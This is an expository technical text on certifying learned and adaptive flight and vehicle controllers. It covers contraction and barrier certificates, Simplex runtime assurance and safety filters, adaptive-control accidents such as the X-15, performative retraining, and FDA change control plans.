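Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a controller and a metric together for a quadrotor model with ten state variables. They included bound propagation in the training and stopped once the calculation had proved contraction over the whole chosen region. Training took under 11 minutes on a desktop computer. The region covers positions up to 10 metres from the centre and speeds up to 5 metres per second along each axis, with roll and pitch angles up to 22.5 degrees.

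An efficient way to check for contraction made this possible. The condition involves a 10-by-10 table of numbers, each known only to lie within a range. Testing every combination of upper and lower limits would take 2¹⁰⁰ calculations, more than 10³⁰. Harapanahalli and colleagues used a theorem that gives the same answer with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, calculations.

To follow a route, the drone runs the network once on its actual state and once on the state it should be in, then adds the difference between the two outputs to the planned command. If the drone starts close enough to the route, and the route stays far enough inside the certified region, the proof guarantees that the drone converges to the route.

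The guaranteed convergence is slow. Distance in the learned metric shrinks by about 10 per cent a second, but it can be between one and about seven times the ordinary distance. The proof therefore allows the ordinary distance to grow at first, and guarantees that it is below its starting value only after about 20 seconds. The actual drone may converge much faster.

The proof also does not ensure that the drone stays in the region. In simulations from 100 random starting states, some runs left it, though all of those later returned and converged to the route. The method does not limit the controller's commands either. A real motor has a maximum thrust, and if a command exceeds it, the loop no longer matches the one in the proof. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

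### Unknown and random plants

Most of these methods start from known equations for the plant, although Hu and colleagues estimate theirs from recorded data. *LUCID* (Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that needs no equations and works directly from recorded pairs of states and next states. The tool also allows for random disturbances. If these have no upper limit, safety can never be certain, so the tool calculates a lower bound on the probability of staying safe.

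LUCID constructs a barrier B that is never negative and meets these conditions:

- B is at most η at every starting state, where η is below 1.
- B is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- From any state, the average value of B rises by at most *c* in one step.

After T steps, the average of B is at most η + cT. Since B is at least 1 wherever the state is unsafe, the chance of being in an unsafe state at that time cannot exceed this average. A slightly longer argument extends the limit to the whole run:

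probability of staying safe ≥ 1 − (η + cT)

In the tool's introductory example, x(next) = 0.5x plus random noise. The state starts within 0.5 of the centre, and anything beyond 0.9 is unsafe. LUCID found η = 0.006 and c = 0.004, which certifies a probability of at least 93 per cent that the state stays safe over 15 steps. The true probability is much higher. The noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.1, and reaching 0.9 in one step from any starting state would take a disturbance of at least 6.5 standard deviations.

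The limits were looser on harder problems. LUCID took 94 minutes to certify 54 per cent safety over five steps for a model with three state variables, in which a car with a neural controller overtakes another vehicle. On two other benchmarks it certified 63 and 52 per cent. Monte Carlo simulations from selected starting points estimated safety at about 95 to 100 per cent on the reported benchmarks. However, each simulated estimate covers only one starting point, whereas LUCID's limits cover every state in the starting set.

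These limits are far from aviation's targets. At ten steps a second, an hour has 36,000 steps, so certifying a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for one hour would require *c* to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The benchmark guarantees also apply only to the behaviour that LUCID estimated from its data. Casablanca and colleagues explain that a user can extend them to the real system by adding a large enough margin for estimation error, but this makes the result more conservative. The method also assumes that the full state is measured and that samples are independent, but consecutive records from a car's log are not independent.

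### When the model is wrong

The main objection to certificate functions is that they prove properties of a model, which may differ from the real plant. In the lane-keeping loop, for example, the proof with V = x² is correct when measurements are current, but the same controller is unstable near the centre when measurements are three steps old. To cover the delay, engineers would have to add the three previous measurements to the state and find a certificate with four variables instead of one.

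Engineers can answer part of this objection by proving the result for a range of plants. Suppose the real actuator multiplies every command by an unknown factor *g*, so that x(next) = x + gu. With the cubic controller, V = x² falls throughout the region between −1 and 1 for any *g* above 0 and below 4. The linear analysis gave a gain margin of four only near the centre, and the certificate extends it to the whole region of attraction.

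Other errors reduce what engineers can prove. If the model's prediction can be wrong by up to 0.05 in either direction at each step, V still falls whenever the deviation is between 0.11 and 0.94. The vehicle therefore returns to within 0.11 of the centre from any deviation up to 0.94, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it gets any closer. If the error can exceed about 0.19, there is no deviation at which V is certain to fall.

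Data can help engineers set these limits. Hu and colleagues assume they know which terms may appear in the plant's equations but not the coefficients. In the lane-keeping example, this would mean knowing that the next state depends on *x* and *u* but not how strongly it depends on each. Noisy measurements leave a range of possible coefficients, so Hu and colleagues look for a controller and certificate that work for all of them.

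This works well for uncertainty about known effects, such as a vehicle's exact mass or an actuator's strength. It works much less well for effects the engineers left out, because if the list of terms omits one that matters, no choice of coefficients gives the right equations. Data-driven limits on the error have a similar weakness, because they apply only to conditions like those in which the engineers collected the data. A limit based on tests on dry roads does not cover ice, however large the certified region is.

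## Runtime monitors and backup controllers

Certificate functions suit small controllers with few state variables, and many learned controllers are far too large for them. With runtime assurance, engineers can leave such a controller unproved and add a simpler one that takes over before the system becomes unsafe. The proof then has to cover only the simpler controller and the switching mechanism.

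Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give two reasons why runtime assurance helps certification. The protective part does not become harder to verify when the learned controller becomes more complex, and developers do not have to verify it again when they retrain the learned controller. Both advantages depend on the protective part working for any command the learned controller might give. Hobbs and colleagues also say that runtime assurance should add to developers' confidence in the main controller and cannot replace it.

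### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture adds three parts to the plant and the learned controller:

- a backup controller that is simple enough to verify
- a monitor that checks how close the system is to danger
- a switching rule that decides which controller's command reaches the plant

The monitor has to check whether the backup could still recover, because waiting until the system is in an unsafe state is too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not crashed yet but which no controller can save. If a car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and is 20 metres from a wall, the backup has to take over before the speed exceeds about 18 metres per second.

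Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, for example with a Lyapunov function, so the monitor only has to check whether the current state is one of them. This needs little computing power in flight, but for complicated vehicles the calculated set may be much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state and check that it ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a standstill or a holding pattern. This works for more complicated vehicles, but the simulation becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

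The second approach allows even the backup to be a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup with checks during operation. If the backup produces no new plan that passes the check, the system can follow the last plan that did. Mehmood and colleagues applied this to simulated groups of F-16 fighters and proved that the aircraft would not collide, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The proof now depends on the monitor and its model of the aircraft.

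### Setting the switching threshold

Suppose a large network steers the vehicle in the lane-keeping example, and the cubic controller is the backup. The proof with V = x² shows that the backup recovers from any deviation below 1. A steering limiter prevents the network from adding more than 0.15 to the deviation in one step. The backup takes over when the deviation exceeds a threshold.

In the worst case, the vehicle is exactly at the threshold, so the network still has control and adds 0.15. The result must be below 1, so the threshold must be below 0.85. If the switch takes effect one step late, the network can add another 0.15, and the threshold must be below 0.70. In general,

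threshold < 1 − 0.15 × (steps of delay + 1)

and with six steps of delay no threshold works. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general method, which shrinks the recoverable region by a margin based on the length of a time step and the fastest possible change in the state.

A lower threshold makes the network less useful. A vehicle that has to move 0.8 from the centre to pass a parked van can do so with immediate switching but not with a one-step delay. The table also assumes that in ordinary driving the deviation follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3:

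| Delay in steps | Threshold must be below | Share of steps above the threshold | Remaining volume if six variables shrink equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.5% | 38% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 2% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 7% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 18% | 0.4% |

Engineers can recover some of this loss if the monitor predicts the effect of each proposed command instead of assuming the worst case. At a deviation of 0.95, it could then let the network steer back towards the centre. Hobbs and colleagues give an algorithm of this kind, which accepts a command whenever the predicted next state is recoverable. Such a monitor needs a model of the plant, and engineers must add a further margin to allow for any error in that model.

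### Filters that change a command as little as possible

A Simplex switch replaces the whole command, whereas a safety filter changes only as much of it as necessary. The usual filter uses a barrier function to work out which commands are safe, then picks the safe command closest to the proposed one:

minimise (u − u_proposed)², subject to the barrier condition

In the lane-keeping example, the condition could be that the vehicle may cover at most half of the remaining distance to 1 in each step. At a deviation of 0.8, the remaining distance is 0.2, so the filter cuts a proposed +0.15 to +0.10. It would not change +0.05 or any moderate command towards the centre. The vehicle can approach 1 but never reach it. This guarantee holds only if the actuators can always carry out at least one safe command, and a vehicle at 0.99 would still need a margin against gusts.

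Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a related method on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, blends the pilot's command with a backup command for a level 180-degree turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The software simulates the turn from the current state to find how close the aircraft would come to a limit. The weight λ is near 0 when the aircraft would stay well clear and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe region.

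A human pilot flew 14 test scenarios over five flights and deliberately tried to break the limits. Guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and on the correct side of a virtual boundary. Singletary and colleagues say the aircraft stayed within the limits in every test, but they also report that the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails had capped the commanded g-force, but the aircraft's response was more complicated than the model assumed. The formal guarantee depends on this model, which treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind.

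These flights show that the method works on a real fighter with a hostile pilot. Guardrails is also designed to supervise AI controllers, but it did not supervise any in these tests. The fourteen passes are also statistically compatible with a failure rate of about one in five in such tests.

### ASTM F3269

The standards body ASTM turned this approach into an aviation standard, F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), helped applicants show an aviation authority that a protective architecture constrained a drone's complex functions. The next edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), applies to aircraft systems generally and presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance at design time. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it makes it possible to use filters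 as well as switches. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, a group that included engineers from the FAA and Boeing, explained the reasoning behind the revision.

ASTM requires the protective components to meet the design assurance level set by the safety assessment. If losing pitch control would be catastrophic, the monitor, backup and switch would normally have to meet level A. Engineers know how to meet level A with conventional software, but there is no agreed way to do so with neural networks.

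This works only if the protective part stays simple. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns that the switching logic may itself have to make decisions under uncertainty, perhaps using machine learning. Assuring the protection would then be at least as hard as assuring the learned function. The logic is simple if it compares a measured altitude with a limit, but not if it has to determine from a camera image whether a road is clear.

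### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in autumn 2014. It is a Simplex system whose main controller is the pilot. The computer continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path reaches a safety buffer above the ground, the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up at 5g.

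Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, called three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

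Preventing collisions was the third priority in the design of Auto GCAS, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly, and pilots can switch it off. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably do so after a single unnecessary pull-up.

Researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, to decide how late the system should act. The designers concluded that pilots would not consider an activation a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Acting this late leaves little room for error. When Delecki and colleagues simulated a version of this system, small errors in the measured roll angle just before the pull-up were enough to cause crashes.

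The rescue shows that the system can save an aircraft, but one success is not enough to estimate its failure rate. Hobbs and colleagues put its reliability at 98 per cent. If this means it works in 98 of 100 emergencies, it would prevent most crashes after a pilot blacks out, but that rate would be far too low for a network that needed rescuing on every flight.

### Safety nets for collision-avoidance networks

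A Simplex monitor checks for dangerous states. The safety nets that Christensen and colleagues built for two simplified collision-avoidance systems instead rely on a stored list of correct answers for the grid points where a network's output differs from the table it approximates.

The horizontal system chooses between five options: no alert, or a weak or strong turn left or right. The vertical system has nine options, such as climbing at 1,500 feet a minute or more. Christensen and colleagues divided the horizontal table into 40 parts with 53,792 grid points each, and the vertical table into nine parts with about four million each. They trained one small network per part on all its points. They kept no separate test data, because the networks only had to memorise the table. In flight, the software would round the measured situation to the nearest grid point before checking the list.

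| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of all networks | 3.2 MB | 1.4 MB |
| Size of the stored answers | 1.5 MB | 221 MB |
| Time per decision on a workstation | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The two systems need a new decision only about once a second, so even a much slower flight computer should be fast enough. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the vertical system to about 20 megabytes.

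A worse network only makes the list longer, and the combined system still matches the table at every grid point. The gap that EASA's generalisation bounds are meant to limit is therefore exactly zero at those points, which is a stronger guarantee than any statistical bound.

There is no such guarantee between grid points. The horizontal grid's bearings are 9 degrees apart, and at long range its distances jump from 40,000 to 48,000 feet, so the software would treat an aircraft 43,000 feet away as if it were 40,000 feet away. The original tables interpolate between neighbouring points, so their answer might differ. Rounding makes the closed loop easier to check, as Bak and Tran had already noted, but engineers would still have to check it.

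The study's horizontal system also fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the real standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full version would need about 1.2 billion grid points per part for the horizontal system and 130 million for the vertical one. If nine vertical networks of that size made errors at the same rate as in the study, the stored answers would take up about 440 of the flight computer's 512 megabytes, even in compact form.

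A simple range check can detect an input outside the table, but another part of the aircraft then has to decide what to do. Engineers cannot build this kind of safety net for a camera-based controller, because nobody has a table of correct answers for every possible image.

### When the protection fails

A monitor can fail for the same reason as the controller it supervises. Suppose the lane-keeping network and the monitor share a sensor that reads 0.2 too low, and the threshold for switching to the backup is 0.84. The network can then keep control until the true deviation is 1.04, where the backup can no longer recover. Lowering the threshold to 0.64 would fix this, but only if engineers know that the error never exceeds 0.2. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) reports that running several copies of the same software doesn't help much with design faults or with errors that learned components share.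 It recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, which could mean adding radar to a camera.

A wrong measurement can also make the backup dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues note that if the navigation unit failed, Auto GCAS could roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks for missing or implausible signals and does not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed. This is reasonable when a trained pilot is flying, but it would leave a learned controller without protection.

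Switching between controllers can create a new feedback loop. Suppose the lane-keeping network is faulty and always steers outwards by 0.15, and the backup takes over as soon as the deviation reaches 0.84. From 0.80 the vehicle moves to 0.95, and the backup brings it back through 0.90 to 0.82. The network then regains control and pushes it out to 0.97. The vehicle never leaves the recoverable region, but it stays between about 0.72 and 0.99 indefinitely. Engineers can make the backup keep control until the deviation falls below 0.3. The controllers switch less often, but the vehicle swings across most of the lane about every ten steps. A better rule for this fault would lock the network out until someone has examined it.

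Sources disagree about whether filters solve this problem. Hobbs and colleagues say optimisation-based filters avoid the abrupt changes of a switch, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives the chattering of safety filters as one reason to prefer Simplex on small computers. In the F-16 tests, the aircraft bounced gently up and down while the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, because the weight λ kept changing. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by giving the backup more authority near the limit, but they wanted the pilot to keep some control.

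The backup also has limits. If gusts can add 0.1 to the deviation at each step, the cubic controller recovers only from deviations below about 0.88. The gusts also act while the network has control, so the deviation can grow by 0.25 per step. Together, these effects lower the threshold in the worked example from 0.85 to about 0.63 with immediate switching, and from 0.70 to about 0.38 with one step of delay. Two backups can also conflict, for example if one commands a descent to avoid another aircraft when the ground is close. Hobbs and colleagues describe an integrated system that looks for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but this greatly increases cost and development time. A cheaper design deals with the most urgent danger first and may break a less important limit, such as the edge of a no-fly zone.

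Some tasks have no safe fallback. A car can often stop safely, but stopping in a motorway lane creates a new hazard, and an aircraft that could circle at altitude cannot do so when it is about to touch down. An automatic insulin pump has no safe default, because too little insulin can harm a patient as well as too much. In such cases the backup has to carry out a basic version of the task, which makes it harder to verify. If it can do the task well enough, a learned controller may be unnecessary. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller would meet the requirements, since the extra parts add cost and can fail too.

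### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A Simplex monitor can work without recognising an unfamiliar input if another sensor still measures the danger correctly. If snow confuses the lane-keeping network, for example, a correct deviation measurement from another sensor still triggers the backup at the usual threshold. The monitor does need to recognise unfamiliar inputs when only the learned component can detect the danger, as when a camera network fails to detect a pedestrian.

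There is much less evidence that monitors can do this. *Science of Safe AI* notes that monitoring during operation is limited because the correct answer is not available for comparison, and it lists the response to unknown events as an open design problem. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes setting monitors' thresholds using failures found in testing. This should help with similar failures, but it provides little assurance about those that testing missed. Any measured detection rate has the weakness that the National Academies identified, because it applies only to the kinds of novelty that the testers included.

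False alarms would be a problem even with a good detector. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 1 per cent of familiar ones, and one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar. It would raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones in a million images. At 20 images a second, that is a false alarm every five seconds on average. The car could wait for several alarms in a row before switching to the backup, but in the lane-keeping example each extra step of waiting would lower the safe threshold by another 0.15.

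## Systems that keep learning after approval

The learned controllers discussed so far have fixed weights while operating. Some controllers instead change their settings from second to second, and many models receive new weights every few months, trained on data that their earlier decisions helped to produce. In both cases, the system in use can come to differ from the one the regulator assessed.

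### Adaptive control

A controller's gains are the numbers that set how strongly it responds to an error. An adaptive controller changes its gains while it operates, which is useful when the behaviour of the system it controls changes a lot. For example, a control surface that turns an aircraft sharply in dense air has little effect in thin air.

Aircraft already use a limited form of adaptation called gain scheduling. Engineers calculate a set of control gains in advance for each combination of speed, altitude and configuration, and the flight computer looks up the right set. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) explains that engineers can test each set at the flight condition they chose it for. They cannot do the same for a damaged wing, because a wing can be damaged in countless ways. Researchers have therefore built controllers that calculate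 suitable gains in flight.

### Why stability margins do not carry over

Engineers use stability margins to allow for differences between their model and the real aircraft. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, gives dents, dirt and weight distribution as examples. In the lane-keeping loop, the controller u = −kx with *k* = 0.5 has a gain margin of four, because the loop becomes unstable when *k* reaches 2.

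Suppose the controller now raises its gain whenever it sees an error:

k(next) = k + 0.1x²

This can destabilise the loop, although it looks sensible because a lasting error suggests that the controller is too weak. Gusts keep disturbing the vehicle, and x² is never negative, so *k* can only rise. If random gusts have a standard deviation of 0.1 per step, *k* climbs from 0.5 to 2 in about 1,100 steps, or 22 seconds at 50 decisions a second, and the loop then diverges. A margin of four measured at the start would have been correct only at that moment.

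Checking every possible gain separately is not enough either. Suppose a controller switches between two settings, which produce these loops:

- Setting A: x(next) = 1.5y, y(next) = 0.4x
- Setting B: x(next) = 0.4y, y(next) = 1.5x

A controller that switches between two stable settings can make a loop unstable. Suppose setting A is the stable loop from the Lyapunov example and setting B is the same loop with its variables swapped, so it is stable too. If the controller alternates between them, the state x = 0, y = 1 moves to x = 1.5, y = 0 and then to x = 0, y = 2.25, growing by half at each step. VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall (2017) note in *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* that classical stability analysis assumes a linear system whose rules stay the same over time, and that adaptation violates this assumption.

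A controller that keeps learning can also go wrong in calm conditions, when its commands are small compared with the measurement errors. Suppose it estimates the strength of its actuator by dividing the vehicle's movement by the command. If the command is only 0.001 and the measurement is wrong by 0.01, the estimate is wrong by 10. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes the result, known as "bursting". The controller works well for a long time while its estimates drift, then suddenly starts to oscillate. The oscillation provides enough information to correct the estimates, and the loop settles again. A long record of smooth operation is therefore weak evidence that such a controller is safe.

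Engineers can add a small probing signal to keep the data informative, but this makes control less accurate. They can also stop learning when errors are small. According to Jacklin, such fixes are difficult to verify mathematically but much easier to evaluate in simulation.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew as high as 350,000 feet. One of the three built had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, explain that the controller monitored its output for oscillations at about 0.5 hertz. It lowered the gain when they exceeded a threshold and raised it otherwise. The design kept the gain close to the edge of instability to get the strongest response available at each altitude. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the two with fixed gains.

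On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15 to a peak of 266,000 feet. During the climb, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded the controls. NASA (2015) traces it to a commercial motor in an experiment on the wing, which produced electrical arcs in thin air. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin at about 118,000 feet, in an upside-down dive. Seconds later, the MH-96 adaptive control system began a limit cycle, an oscillation that neither grows nor dies away, which prevented him from pulling out of the dive. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet, killing him.

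The adaptive controller was only one of several causes. According to NASA, a modified flight instrument did not show which mode it was in, and ground staff did not tell Adams about the faults they could see. Engineers had known about the limit cycle but considered it harmless within its own subsystem. Jeb Orr, who worked on NASA's later analysis, said designers relying only on simulation might have missed this failure. His team used describing functions, an older mathematical technique for predicting when a non-linear loop will oscillate.

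Dydek and colleagues reconstructed the flight in simulation by assuming that one control surface lost 80 per cent of its effect. The simulation reproduced the drift, the spin and the limit cycle, but not the recovery from the spin. A modern adaptive controller with a stability proof completed the manoeuvre under the same simulated fault. They conclude that such a controller would have made every X-15 flight safe, which goes well beyond their evidence from one simulated fault whose size they had to assume. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call the crash the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. That record is weak evidence about the technology's safety, because so few crews have flown with it.

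### A neural network on an F-15

NASA later used a modified F-15 fighter to test a neural network that learned in flight. For the first series of flights, in 2003, engineers trained a network beforehand on wind-tunnel data and only recorded its outputs during the flights. In the second series, starting in 2005, a learning network helped control the aircraft. This network took 31 inputs and adjusted the flight computer's commands whenever the aircraft's motion differed from that of a reference model.

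The team then imitated a failure by holding one of the tail surfaces still. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) reported that learning generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch, but that pilots also experienced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll. In this kind of oscillation, the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other. The pilot was a second adaptive controller in the same loop, so a proof that covered only the network and the aircraft would not have revealed this problem.

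### The certification gaps

Jacklin assessed adaptive controllers against DO-178B, the version of the flight-software standard then in force. By Jacklin's count, only six of 25 kinds of required evidence were harder to produce for adaptive software than for ordinary software. But these six include the requirements, the verification plan and the test cases, on which most of the other evidence depends.

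| Evidence | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Engineers cannot list every kind of damage, and stability margins no longer define good performance |
| Correct learning | Several sets of weights may fit the data equally well, or none may fit |
| Speed of recovery | A Lyapunov proof can show that the loop recovers eventually, but not that it recovers in time |
| Test cases | Engineers often find workable learning rates by trial and error, so they have no values to fix in advance |

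Faster learning can make the loop unstable when measurements are noisy and the model is incomplete, so it does not solve the recovery problem. Lyapunov proofs also rely on a model of the plant, which may no longer apply after the damage that the controller is supposed to handle. Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues argue that L1 adaptive control addresses some of these problems. It filters the controller's commands so that fast learning does not cause equally fast movements of the control surfaces.

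By 2008, the FAA had certified no adaptive flight controllers except those using gain scheduling. Some developers said existing methods already satisfied every guideline. Jacklin agreed that an applicant could write all the documents, but said that DO-178B gives no measure of whether they are adequate and that there was no approved example to compare them with.

Civil regulators still limit their first AI approvals to systems that do not learn in service. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) notes that the FAA's roadmap separates "learned" AI, which developers train before use, from "learning" AI, which changes during operation and would need extra monitoring.

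### An adaptive controller with limits

NASA, which approves its own rockets, has gone further. Its Space Launch System has a conventional gain-scheduled controller, and an adaptive part multiplies that controller's commands by a factor *k*. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, describe a rule that, leaving out its limits and simplifying one filter, amounts to

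rate of change of k = c × [error term − oscillation term − (k − 1)]

The constant *c* sets the speed of adaptation. If the rocket responds too slowly, the error term raises *k*. If the commands contain fast oscillations, for example because the rocket is bending or its fuel is sloshing, the oscillation term lowers *k*. The last term pulls *k* back to 1, where the conventional controller works as if there were no adaptive part. The rule that produced the runaway gain in the lane-keeping example had no such term.

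The designers also limited *k* to between 0.5 and 2, matching the usual requirement that a rocket's control loop stay stable if its gain halves or doubles. A rocket with exactly that margin would have none left when *k* reached either limit, so adaptation uses some of the margin that would otherwise cover errors in the model. Because *k* can vary over time, engineers calculated how much variation the loop could tolerate, in addition to checking fixed values.

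No single analysis covered the whole design. The Lyapunov proof, which required changes to the algorithm, covered the error term and the return to 1. The team used describing functions for the oscillation term, which the proof did not cover. Ordinary Monte Carlo runs hardly exercised the adaptive part because the conventional controller could handle the conditions in them, so the team added extreme cases designed to make the controller fail. In 2013, an F/A-18 imitated the rocket's motion on 95 test trajectories. In detailed simulations, adaptation increased the gain margin by an average of 5 decibels, a factor of about 1.8.

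On the uncrewed Artemis I launch in November 2022, *k* generally stayed within 10 per cent of 1. The main exception came as the boosters burned out, when NASA had expected uneven thrust. The controller was also more active in roll than simulations had predicted, probably because of friction missing from the models. The flight is good evidence that the adaptive part does no harm in normal conditions, but little evidence of how it performs in emergencies, since none occurred. The rocket carried astronauts on 1 April 2026 (Drake, 2026, *NASA's Artemis II launched on first crewed moon mission*).

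This design lacks much of what made adaptive control attractive. It can only turn one conventional controller up or down within fixed limits, so it cannot learn to fly a badly damaged vehicle, but those limits also made the design possible to analyse.

### Retraining on data the model has shaped

A model that developers retrain is fixed between updates, so engineers can test it, but each version affects the data for the next. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, proved when repeated retraining settles down. It does so if

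ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. Training minimises a measure of error called the loss. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how quickly its slope changes when the data or the parameters change. By the theorem, retraining converges to a single stable version if the data respond weakly enough to the model.

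In the earlier house-price example, suppose the model predicts the average price as one number, θ, and the next average price is 1 + εθ. A model trained by minimising squared error will learn that average, which gives

θ(next) = 1 + εθ

For this loss, γ and β are both 1, so retraining settles if ε is below 1:

| Retraining round | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
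| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 7.44 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 25.96 |

With ε = 0.5, each round halves the prediction's distance from 2. With ε = 1.2, the prediction grows without limit, even though every round of training works perfectly. Moving the prediction only part of the way towards the new value each time would slow the growth but not stop it. If ε were −1.2, high predictions would push prices down, and the predictions would swing back and forth by increasing amounts. Smaller updates could then make them settle.

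Stability does not guarantee a good outcome. At θ = 2 the model predicts the average price exactly, but that price would have been 1 if the model had always predicted zero. Perdomo and colleagues likewise distinguish a model that is best for the data it produces from one that produces the best overall result.

The theorem's conditions are also strict. The loss of a large neural network usually has many valleys, so γ may not exist. Nobody knows ε before deployment, though a developer could estimate it by releasing slightly different versions at different sites and comparing the data. The estimate would hold only for changes of a similar size.

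### A warning system that erases its own evidence

In medicine, a successful warning can prevent the event it predicted. Suppose 100 patients have the same symptoms, and 40 of them would deteriorate without treatment. A hospital model learns this from old records and alerts staff whenever the predicted risk is above 20 per cent. Staff treat all 100 patients, and only 10 deteriorate.

The alert has protected 30 patients, but in the records 90 of its 100 warnings look false. If the developer retrains the model on these records, it learns that the pattern carries a 10 per cent risk and stops sending alerts. Without them, 40 patients deteriorate in the next period. The following version learns from those cases and turns the alerts back on, so the system protects patients only in every other period.

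The theorem requires the data to respond only weakly to the model, but here a small change in predicted risk near 20 per cent switches treatment on or off for all these patients. Training on all past records does not solve the problem either. If the records start with one period of untreated patients, the average risk falls from 40 to 25 and then to 20 per cent, and the alerts stop. From then on, they are off in one period out of every three.

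These numbers are invented, but treatment has also hidden risk in real patient records. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models which learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Hospitals had treated these patients as high-risk and often sent them straight to intensive care, which improved their survival. A model that used this pattern to send them home would have denied them the care that lowered their death rate.

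A harmful model can also look accurate when its predictions affect treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from 100 patients because a model classes them as hopeless, and all of them die, the records will show 100 correct predictions, even if 40 would have survived with care.

Recording who received an alert and what treatment followed helps, but if staff treat every flagged patient, there are no untreated patients for comparison. The hospital could withhold 5 per cent of alerts at random. In the example, this would affect five patients in each 100, and an average of 1.5 more of them would deteriorate. That is hard to justify for a warning already known to work, and five patients are far too few for a reliable estimate. A safer option is to run the model before release without showing staff its predictions, and keep those records for judging later versions, although the records become less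 useful as ordinary care changes.

### Change control plans for medical devices

US law normally requires a new FDA review when a manufacturer makes a significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, it has also allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another application. The FDA published its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

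| Part | What the manufacturer states in advance |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Which changes it intends, whether the software makes them automatically, and whether they will be the same at every site |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain and test the model, what results count as a pass, and how updates will reach users |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect |

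If an update fails the agreed tests, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan. Changes outside the plan, and most changes to the plan, can still need a new review. The device also has to keep its intended use. In one example from the guidance, a plan for software that monitors intensive care patients might allow retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects as many real emergencies. If the manufacturer then found that the software could predict emergencies and wanted to advertise this, it would need a new application.

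The FDA had accepted a plan for later changes even before the 2022 law, when it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps staff take ultrasound images of the heart, in February 2020. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn do not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified them at the first assessment, so they do not trigger a new assessment.

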